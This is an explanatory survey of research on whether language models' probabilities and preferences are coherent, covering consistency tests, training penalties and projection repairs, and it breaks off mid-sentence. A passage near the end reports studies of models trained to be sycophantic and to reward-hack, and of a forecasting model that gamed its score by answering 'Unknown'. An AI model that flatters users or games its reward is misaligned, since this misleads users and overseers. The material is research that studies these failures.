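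Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session, then compared the model's direct answer with the probability calculated from its other answers. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the direct answer were 0.35 and the calculated probability 0.307, the residual would be about 0.20. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

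A residual can mean that the model's judgements contradict each other, or just that its answers change with the wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest rewording noise, whereas residuals of 0.3 in all three wordings would show persistent incoherence. To estimate the persistent part, Potash averaged each item's residuals over the wordings, squared these averages, and took their mean over all items. He then subtracted the noise that would remain after averaging over three wordings, and took the square root.

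| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

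For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two routes differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the discrepancy. Gemini's varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

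The persistent part can exceed the mean residual because squaring gives large residuals more weight. This explains DeepSeek's figures, because its two routes agreed almost exactly on most items and differed widely on a few. The persistent part was statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimates rest on 83 cases, though, and Opus's true value could be as high as 0.14.

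The direction of the error also varied from item to item, so a developer couldn't fix it by adding a constant to every answer.

Potash found no sign that longer reasoning makes answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but the models differ in many other ways. A better comparison is between a model's attempts at three wordings of the same question, since it sometimes reasoned for longer on one wording than another. The longer attempts were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was significant for any model. All seven models reasoned before answering, so this doesn't settle whether some reasoning is better than none.

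Large residuals were a useful warning of inaccurate answers. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. This is partly inevitable, because when answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. As with the betting score, the contradiction doesn't show which. Across all cases, the combined estimate was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

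### Simple rules and missing numbers

The same models passed Potash's simpler checks. When asked for the probability of each possible state in separate sessions, every model gave answers that typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The two routes also agreed closely on items that needed only a short calculation with all the numbers provided. They differed most on fictional claims with several connected parts, where the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words such as "almost always correct". On those items, the mean residual ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

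But models can break even a simple rule when the prompt gives them nothing to calculate from. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. The two answers should sum to 100 per cent. The average sum was 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points too high for 14 models, but 5.1 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These averages understate the incoherence in individual scenarios, because sums that are too high partly cancel out sums that are too low.

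When a scenario stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25 per cent of applicants, the average error fell to zero. This helps to explain why the models in Potash's study did much better on the same kind of rule, since their prompts contained records from which a model could work out an answer. Those models were also newer.

Cho and Koshiyama also found that five models rarely broke the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, with violations in 0 to 10 per cent of cases. The models did worse when the evidence for an outcome grew step by step. In 27 to 47 per cent of these cases, a probability moved the wrong way at some point. The second test is less strict, because the rules of probability alone don't determine how much a piece of evidence should count, or even in which direction. The test depends on the chosen evidence clearly pointing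 one way.

### Calibration is not enough

Developers usually judge a model's stated confidence by its calibration, but the earlier rain example showed that calibrated answers can contradict each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibrated confidence can also be uninformative. A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly can report a confidence of 0.6 every time. It is then perfectly calibrated on its own answers, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

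The CoherenceBench tests in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* also check for contradictions. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and then stated its confidence in each answer. If the model had been coherent, its confidence in the different answers to a question would have summed to 1. The sums differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, which means the model was often nearly certain of about six incompatible answers.

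They also measured confidence as the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer. These shares were much better calibrated, and they sum to 1 for each question by construction. Like a softmax, though, this calculation doesn't constrain how confidence on one question relates to confidence on another. To test that relation, Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", and compared the model's confidence before and after telling it who the director was. Knowing the director should make the question easier, but the model was less confident in 31 per cent of cases.

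That figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the director being a particular person, and a probability of 1 to that person having been born in France. It can coherently give "France" a probability of at least 0.8. If it is then told that the director was someone else, about whom it has little information, its confidence in any birthplace should fall. Shares based on 16 attempts also fluctuate by chance.

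Calibration and some kinds of coherence can improve together, although neither guarantees the other. When Matta and colleagues told a small Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22 per cent and its violations of the product rule for two-step questions fell by 41 per cent, but its answers remained almost as sensitive to paraphrasing as before. These results only partly support their suggestion that calibration and coherence are unrelated.

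### Choices between portfolios

A model's own choices can be incoherent too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to reply with a single letter. The network gives each letter one score, so the ranking of options within one menu is always transitive, as with reward scores. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether choices from separate menus also fit a single ranking.

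One test of coherence is how often a model that prefers portfolio A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A model that chose at random would do so half the time. Eleven of the models tested did so in 95.7 to 100 per cent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent.

Before calculating these figures, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any preference for a position. That preference was often strong, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several other models chose one of the letters with near certainty when both options were the same portfolio. The high transitivity scores therefore describe the ranking after this correction. Asking about each pair in only one order may produce less consistent choices when the options are close.

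The models did worse when offered a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to the other two. Adding it should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, as a softmax over independently scored options would guarantee, but every model's odds shifted. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, equivalent to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 31B had the worst, equivalent to a factor of about 15. A model can thus rank options consistently while the strength of its preferences depends on which other options are available.

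### Jokes, cities and moral dilemmas

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found much more inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

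In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B showed three preferences that no single ranking could produce. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues also used a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. Suppose a model has a fixed score for each option and adds random noise to the scores whenever it chooses. If it picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A's score is further above C's than above B's. Picking A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle, so it would count as fully transitive in the portfolio study.

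The researchers estimated how many violations a single noisy ranking could produce by chance, without assuming a particular formula for the noise. The models nearly always produced more. They still exceeded the estimate on every task when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately, so position bias and changes in wording can't account for all the violations.

The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. The portfolio study recorded only which option a model favoured, after correcting for position, while Chawla and colleagues also examined how strong the preference was. The tasks also differed, because a portfolio has two numbers that a model can combine into one score, whereas many different qualities can influence a comparison of jokes or people.

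### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's inconsistent choices come from switching among several rankings, each of them consistent. In their mixture model, before each choice, the language model draws one ranking at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it with some noise. The combined choices can then form a cycle, just as majority votes among three people with consistent rankings can.

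The researchers estimated how many rankings were needed to describe each model's answers. For the car dilemma, the estimate was effectively one for Gemma 4 31B but 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Several rankings also appeared in factual tasks. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, while its main ranking placed it 41st. They interpret this as confusion about particular facts rather than a conflict of values.

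To check whether the extra rankings only fitted random noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral and half-life tasks, which supports the mixture as a description. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used effectively one ranking, although the earlier test had ruled out a single ranking with independent noise in all eight. Noise that affects several comparisons in the same way could explain this, and the researchers concede they can't distinguish such noise from multiple rankings.

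A test on moral values gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven values, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which gives 21 pairs of values. They repeated the comparisons at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

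In 60 per cent of the sets, the model's favoured options fitted a single ranking. The model chose the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 0.9 every time in only 13 per cent of the sets. A mixture of rankings could have produced the model's choices in only 22 per cent.

A model's favoured options can follow a single ranking even when no mixture of rankings fits its choice probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6. The favoured options follow the ranking A, B, C. In a mixture, however, at most 10 per cent of the rankings drawn can place B above A, and at most 10 per cent can place C above B. At least 80 per cent must therefore place A above B and B above C, so the probability of choosing A over C would have to be at least 0.8, not 0.6.

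This result counts against the mixture as a general explanation, because the model Chawla and colleagues use is one of the mixtures the test rules out. It doesn't refute their findings, because a mixture that doesn't fit exactly can still predict choices better than a single ranking. The two studies also share no language models, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off.

They also found that combining data can create the appearance of a ranking. When they averaged each model's choices over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the averages, although it had failed on all 12 of its separate sets. Averaging moves strong but conflicting preferences towards 0.5, and probabilities close to 0.5 rarely contradict a mixture. This matters for Chawla and colleagues' mixture because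 it does not allow for differences between wordings or orders.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least serious with them in the other.

### Do stronger models give more coherent answers?

Stronger models are more coherent in several of these studies. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, cycles were less common among models that scored higher on a general capability index (a correlation of −0.67). The researchers note that a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend in models' stated preferences.

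Position bias accounts for some of this trend. A model that always picks the first option will produce cycles when the order is random, even if it has no real preferences. After Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a separate experiment with professional tasks, the same exclusion left a weak, non-significant correlation of −0.25. Wang and colleagues argue that choices are incoherent whatever causes the cycles. That is true for a user who asks once, but the cause matters to a developer, who can reduce position bias by asking in both orders.

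Capability also doesn't reliably predict how coherent a particular model is. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models on stock returns, ahead of much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. In *OptimismBench*, Mistral's larger model had a bigger average error than its smaller one. In the portfolio study, the small Llama 3.1 8B handled an irrelevant third option best.

No model met every standard researchers tested it on. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in Potash's study, showed a small but persistent incoherence. In the portfolio study, the models with perfect transitivity scores still changed their odds when an inferior option appeared.

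GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the newest models in these studies, but developers have since released newer ones. The evidence on preferences is older, and the most capable models that Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The portfolio and moral-value studies required an immediate answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason before they choose.

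## How much coherence between answers can training add?

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who contradict themselves and each other, so a model that imitates this text well may be incoherent. Suppose 60 per cent of the writers who discuss whether a bridge will open on time say it will, and 60 per cent of those who discuss whether it will open late say it will be late. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after each question, although the two probabilities should sum to 1.

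*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) answers part of this objection by distinguishing text prediction from later training. If a model's only task is to predict text, an inaccurate picture of the world is not a defect as long as it helps with prediction. But developers usually train models further, for example on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can reward truthfulness. True probabilities are coherent, so a model whose answers are close to them can't contradict itself by much.

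### How accuracy limits incoherence

Suppose every probability a model gives is within e of the true one, and the true probabilities all come from a single distribution. The true probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, so the model's two answers sum to between 1 − 2e and 1 + 2e. For m mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, the sum differs from 1 by at most m × e. If e is 0.02, the sum can be off by up to 0.04 for an event and its opposite, and by up to 0.20 for ten election candidates.

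These are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the sum. A bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked is at most e, however many questions the bettor uses. This profit equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent list, and the true probabilities are a coherent list at a distance of at most e.

Similarly, if the answers in a set of negation pairs are off by e on average, the pairs' sums differ from 1 by at most 2e on average. But small errors barely change the Brier score, as the stock forecasts showed. Accuracy alone produces close agreement only when the answers are very accurate.

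"True probability" here means the best forecast from a fixed body of information. If one prompt contains a headline that the other lacks, two perfect forecasts can sum to more than 1, and the limits don't apply.

### Training on real outcomes

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast events. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and the higher-scoring ones are made more likely. Other language models wrote roughly 52,000 of the questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and another 2,000 were yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The score depended on whether each answer was right and on the probability the model gave it, and did not reward agreement between answers.

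The researchers then tested the forecasts on questions about events up to 2028, using ten consistency checks that Daniel Paleka and colleagues had published in 2025. The checks measure how much an adversary could guarantee to improve the forecasts' score by correcting their contradictions, which is zero for coherent forecasts.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
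| Same question, reworded | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| One event implies another | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two events together | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Event and its opposite | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

A second measure of the same violations improved by 4 per cent on average but also worsened by 37 per cent for negation. The paper's main text gives larger overall improvements, of 44 and 19 per cent, but these don't match its detailed results.

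Training made the model's forecasts more accurate and improved its results on most of the checks, as the argument from accuracy predicts, but the model did worse on the simplest rule. One possible reason is that nearly all the training questions were open-ended and asked only for the model's best guess and its probability. The model therefore had little practice with yes/no questions, and the training design did not include pairs of opposite questions.

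### Rewarding agreement directly

A developer can also train on related questions together. Pres and colleagues describe this with a consistency function φ, which takes a group of questions and the model's answers to them. It equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training considers the average of φ over the answers the model might give, alongside an ordinary objective L that rewards good individual answers. There are three ways to combine them:

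- The hard form maximises L, but only over weights for which the average of φ is 0.
- The soft form maximises L + λ × (average of φ), where λ sets how much agreement counts.
- The projected form finds the nearest distribution over answers that satisfies the constraint, and maximises L minus the distance to it.

In the projected form, the corrected answers are only training targets. The finished model gives its own answers, without a correction step.

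The soft form is a consistency penalty, and a small calculation shows how it trades agreement against fit. Suppose the ordinary objective alone would lead a model to give 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. Training now minimises the squared distance from those two values plus λ times the square of the gap, where the gap is the amount by which the answers' sum exceeds 1. The best compromise has a gap of

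0.1 / (1 + 2λ).

The gap is 0.033 with λ = 1 and 0.005 with λ = 10. It never reaches zero, however large λ is, as long as the ordinary objective favours incoherent answers.

Training one-word answers to agree encourages overconfidence, so a developer who wants coherent probabilities should have the function compare the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model coherently gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.3, and answers "yes" or "no" at random with those probabilities. If it is asked about rain and dry weather in separate sessions, it will say "yes" to both 21 per cent of the time and "no" to both another 21 per cent. A function that checks these one-word answers would penalise the model in 42 per cent of cases, but would never penalise a model that was certain of rain.

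### Penalties from theorems

Andrews proposes penalties that do compare probabilities and cover every rule at once for the questions in a batch. The first is the bettor's guaranteed profit, which linear programming can calculate efficiently. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, it equals 0.05. Lowering either probability by 0.01 reduces it by 0.005, so the penalty pushes both answers down equally. If the true probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, lowering both answers would make the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

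Because this penalty is proportional to the gap, it can close the gap completely. In the calculation above, replacing the squared gap with the bettor's profit makes the gap exactly zero once λ reaches 0.2. For pairs other than the one in that calculation, the result depends on what the network has learned.

The second penalty concerns choices. Suppose an assistant has £10 to spend on apples and bread rolls. When apples cost £2 and rolls £1, it buys 4 apples and 2 rolls. When apples cost £1 and rolls £2, it buys 2 apples and 4 rolls. Each time, the basket it didn't buy would have cost only £8, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. No utility function that values having more of each good can produce both. The penalty is the smallest fraction by which the budgets must shrink for the contradiction to disappear, which is 0.2 here.

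A simple test of this kind leaves little incoherence for training to correct. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 similar budgeting tasks and found average penalties below 0.003. Their tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews expects harder tests to reveal more incoherence. A third penalty, based on Echenique and Saito's theorem, covers choices that combine beliefs with preferences.

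Andrews also recommends comparing answers only within one role. If a developer asks a model to answer as a cautious investor in one batch and as a bold one in another, the answers in the two batches need not agree.

### Training a model to match its later answers

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency penalty on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the prompt. As in the barometer example, the current prediction should equal the average of the possible later predictions, a condition mathematicians call the martingale property. Here the model's own answers take the place of new data.

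For example, suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and would raise A to 0.8 after answering A or lower it to 0.4 after answering B. The expected probability of A on the second attempt is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the prediction drifts by 0.04. If the two later probabilities were 0.7 and 0.45, the expected probability would be 0.60 and there would be no drift.

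Before training, Llama's average predictions drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers added a loss that trains the prediction for an earlier answer to match the prediction for a later one, up to six answers ahead. They trained on one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, and drift fell substantially for both models on that benchmark and two others.

The table shows Llama's accuracy, then its calibration error (lower is better). Seed answers are answers the researchers collected from the model in separate sessions and put into the prompt.

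| Method | TinyMMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, no training | 61.2% / 0.246 | 80.5% / 0.125 | 78.0% / 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds, no training | 46.0% / 0.176 | 62.6% / 0.162 | 50.0% / 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds, no training | 61.2% / 0.128 | 80.7% / 0.126 | 78.0% / 0.197 |
| Consistency training, one seed | 62.3% / 0.123 | 81.5% / 0.194 | 78.0% / 0.114 |
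| Consistency training, five seeds | 62.2% / 0.157 | 80.5% / 0.085 | 77.0% / 0.067 |

Consistency training left accuracy almost unchanged compared with asking once. It improved calibration on all three benchmarks with five seeds, but worsened it on two of them with one seed. On TinyMMLU, the untrained model with five seeds was better calibrated than the trained one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure good calibration.

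They also suggest that the predictions a model settles on are its true beliefs, which it can't express immediately. The second row of the table counts against this. Without seeds, the untrained model's answers also settled, but its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 50.0 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent when it was asked once.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system whose training target is coherent from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements. Its main aim is a system, called the Scientist AI Predictor, that predicts events, including the effects of actions, without acquiring goals of its own. Given a context, it returns the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

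The target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts as a prior probability distribution over possible causal models of the world, which is then conditioned on a fixed set of observations. Because the posterior is a single joint distribution, all answers computed from it are coherent wherever they are defined.

The design handles contradictory text by recording each statement as a claim that a source made, rather than as a fact. Suppose one newspaper writes that a bridge will open in May and another writes that it won't. The training data would record that each newspaper made its claim on a certain date, and both records can be true. Whether the bridge will open in May remains an unknown for the Predictor to estimate. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

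A second component, the Explainer, proposes unknown facts that could account for an observation. When someone has made a claim, these must include the claim itself, so to explain the newspapers, the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge will open. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Potash's test of ordinary models compared two such routes. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to work by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities.

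Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. A coherence penalty alone can't meet this requirement, because it would also be zero for many coherent distributions that fit the observations badly. The loss must therefore also depend on the prior and the data.

### The ideal minimiser and the trained network

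If the loss is exactly zero, the Predictor's answers are coherent because they are the posterior's answers. But a real network won't reach zero loss. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

They assume that the trained network's answers converge to the posterior as training continues, in the sense that the share of queries with an error above some shrinking threshold falls to zero. From this they prove that the Predictor will rarely be very confident when the posterior isn't. But the proof doesn't show that any particular training method achieves this convergence. They also point out that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

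Kim and colleagues prove a theorem with a similar condition. It assumes that training has brought the predictions for all pairs of later attempts within ε of each other, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The drift is then at most a constant times √ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller reduces this limit only tenfold. Their experiment doesn't fully meet the theorem's condition because they trained on attempts only up to six steps ahead. They argue that this matters little because most of the drift occurs early.

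Both results describe what follows if training succeeds. Developers have to measure whether it has succeeded for a particular network, and they usually do so with an average over many queries.

### What a low average penalty allows

Suppose the probabilities a trained model gives for an event and its opposite add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.001 on average. The total could still be off by 0.1 for up to 1 per cent of the pairs, because 1 per cent of 0.1 is 0.001. In a million pairs, that would be 10,000 cases, and a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit staked on each.

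The average also depends on who chooses the questions. If users ask at random, 99 per cent of the pairs may be almost perfectly coherent. A bettor or program looking for contradictions to exploit would use only the other 1 per cent.

More testing can lower the estimate of how common violations are. If a developer tests 3,000 randomly chosen pairs and none misses by more than 0.1, the share of such violations is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this applies only to questions from the same source as the test. Two networks can give identical answers to every weather question in the training data, and so receive the same penalty on those questions, but give different answers about interest rates.

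Coherence can still carry over to new questions in practice. The drift in Kim and colleagues' models also fell on two benchmarks outside the training data, though these had the same multiple-choice format. After Chandak and colleagues trained on events up to April 2025, most kinds of consistency improved for events as late as 2028, but their negation result shows that not every kind has to improve.

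### Coherent but uninformative answers

A model can also avoid a consistency penalty without learning anything. If it answers 0.5 to every yes/no question, its probabilities for any event and the opposite event sum to 1. In Kim and colleagues' test, a model that gave each of five options a probability of 0.2 on every attempt would have no drift.

Adding rules excludes some of these solutions. A model that always answers 0.5 fails when a test includes three mutually exclusive events, because its answers sum to 1.5. But a model that treats all possible outcomes as equally likely satisfies every rule of probability while giving no information about which outcome to expect. Pres and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary objective L in all three forms.

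Chandak and colleagues encountered a similar problem even with a score based on real outcomes. If the model's guess has a true probability p of being right and the model states q, their version of the Brier score has an expected value of

2pq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the chance that the answer is correct, which gives p². For a hard question where p is 0.1, honest guessing earns only 0.01 more than answering "Unknown" with a stated probability of zero. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of cases. Adding a point for each correct answer raised the expected reward for the same guess from 0.01 to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent.

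Training for agreement can raise accuracy even when nobody supplies the correct answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, but it uses "coherence" to mean how well a pretrained model can predict a set of answers from one another, rather than whether the answers obey the rules of probability. If the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.5, and the second 0.8 once it has seen the first, the pair has a joint probability of 0.4. To find a set with a high joint probability, the algorithm repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it from the model, given the answers to all the others.

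They prove that this amounts to preferring answers that have a short description according to the pretrained model. Among methods of that kind, the best accuracy guarantee comes from using the model closest to the process that generates the true answers. The extra accuracy therefore comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and the method can fail if a widespread misconception makes false answers easier to predict from each other than true ones.

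### When agreement training increases sycophancy

A model can also misbehave consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open-weight models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One such behavior was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They trained it with arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6.

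Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25 per cent of 174 runs. The largest average increase in sycophancy, 18.8 percentage points, came from training the network's internal activity to be the same whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. The same method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points.

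Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each habit is. The sycophantic responses all followed much the same pattern of praise and confirmation, while the reward-hacking responses varied widely. Training a model to agree with itself would then strengthen the first habit and weaken the second. Their evidence for this is indirect, and a control experiment suggests that revising the responses also matters. When they trained models on a single response of their own to each prompt, without selecting or revising it, sycophancy hardly changed. When the models revised their responses first, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points.

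The effect of training depends heavily on the starting model. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions, which had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani note that Irpan and colleagues (2025) got good results with the same kind of training on ordinary models. Those models usually gave honest answers to prompts without a misleading cue, so the training reinforced honesty.

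None of the seven methods penalised violations of the probability rules, so the experiment doesn't show that such a penalty would make models more sycophantic. But the penalty might fail to detect sycophancy. Suppose a model tells a user who expects rain that the probability of rain is 0.9 and of dry weather 0.1, and tells a user who expects dry weather the reverse. The probabilities it gives each user sum to 1, so a penalty that compares answers only within a conversation would be zero.

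Pres and colleagues propose comparing answers to prompts that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. This would detect the contradiction but wouldn't show which answer to keep. Africa and Mani also tested a method that makes this kind of comparison and trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the user's opinion. In the models they had made sycophantic, it reduced sycophancy in only 7 of 20 runs.

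## Can incoherent answers be repaired after they are given?

Training leaves some contradictions in place, but a designer can correct a model's answers after it has given them. Projection replaces the answers with the nearest coherent probabilities, so 0.7 for rain and 0.4 for no rain become 0.65 and 0.35. This requires no knowledge of the weather, yet it always makes the two forecasts, taken together, more accurate.

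### Why the nearest coherent list is more accurate

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. The repair reduces the squared distance from the truth, which is the sum of the squared errors, from 0.1² + 0² = 0.01 to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The forecast for no rain gets worse, since it was exactly right at 0.4, but the squared error of the forecast for rain falls by more than the other rises.

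The same holds whenever the truth is coherent. If r is the list of answers, q the nearest coherent list and t the truth, then

|q − t|² ≤ |r − t|² − |r − q|².

The three lists form a triangle. If its angle at q were less than 90 degrees, a short step from q towards t would lead closer to r. Every point between q and t is coherent, because the coherent set contains all weighted averages of its members, so q would not have been the nearest coherent list. So the angle must be at least 90 degrees, which makes the side from r to t the longest. The squared error falls by at least |r − q|², the squared size of the correction.

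The argument also works with the actual outcome in place of the true probabilities, because an outcome list such as (1, 0) is coherent. If it rains, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.245, and if it stays dry, it falls from 0.85 to 0.845. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. It covers continuous proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, but no forecast scores better than a coherent one whatever happens. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) uses the theorem to explain why someone with incoherent beliefs should move to the nearest coherent ones.

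The measure of distance has to match the score, and not every way of restoring coherence improves accuracy. For example, forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.4 for no rain sum to 1.1. Dividing both by 1.1 gives 0.636 and 0.364, which sum to 1, but if it rains, the total squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.264.

### When the assumed relation is false

Projection can make correct forecasts less accurate if the designer specifies the wrong relation. Suppose a designer sets up the repair step to assume that tomorrow will bring either rain or snow, forgetting that it could stay dry. The true probabilities are 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for snow, and the model gives those numbers. Projection raises them to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they sum to 1, which puts each forecast off by 0.1.

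A slightly false relation does less damage. Repair still always reduces the squared error if the answers are more than twice as far from the assumed coherent set as the truth is. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) also extends the accuracy guarantee to a truth that is not perfectly coherent, for projections that make a language model give the same answers to differently worded versions of a question.

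### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Many AI systems divide a task among several models. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, shows that each model's answers can be coherent while the combined answers are not. In one example, four language models each estimated the probability that a particular kind of company would have the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. The options were infrastructure, model labs, applications and other. Exactly one had to be right, so the probabilities should have summed to 1. Each model received only its own question, with no information about the other three, and their estimates were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50.

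Each answer was coherent on its own because it was a single probability between 0 and 1, but the four answers sum to 2.50 instead of 1. Subtracting a quarter of the excess, 0.375, from each answer gives the nearest coherent list: 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. The distance between the two lists is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75, or (2.50 − 1)/2. A bettor who sold the system a quarter of a unit of each option at its original probabilities would make a certain profit of 0.375.

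Kotawala proves a theorem about when coherent parts are enough. It covers systems in which one component supplies the final answer to each question. Let L be the set of combined lists in which every component's own answers are coherent, and let G be the set of combined lists that a single probability distribution could produce. Then

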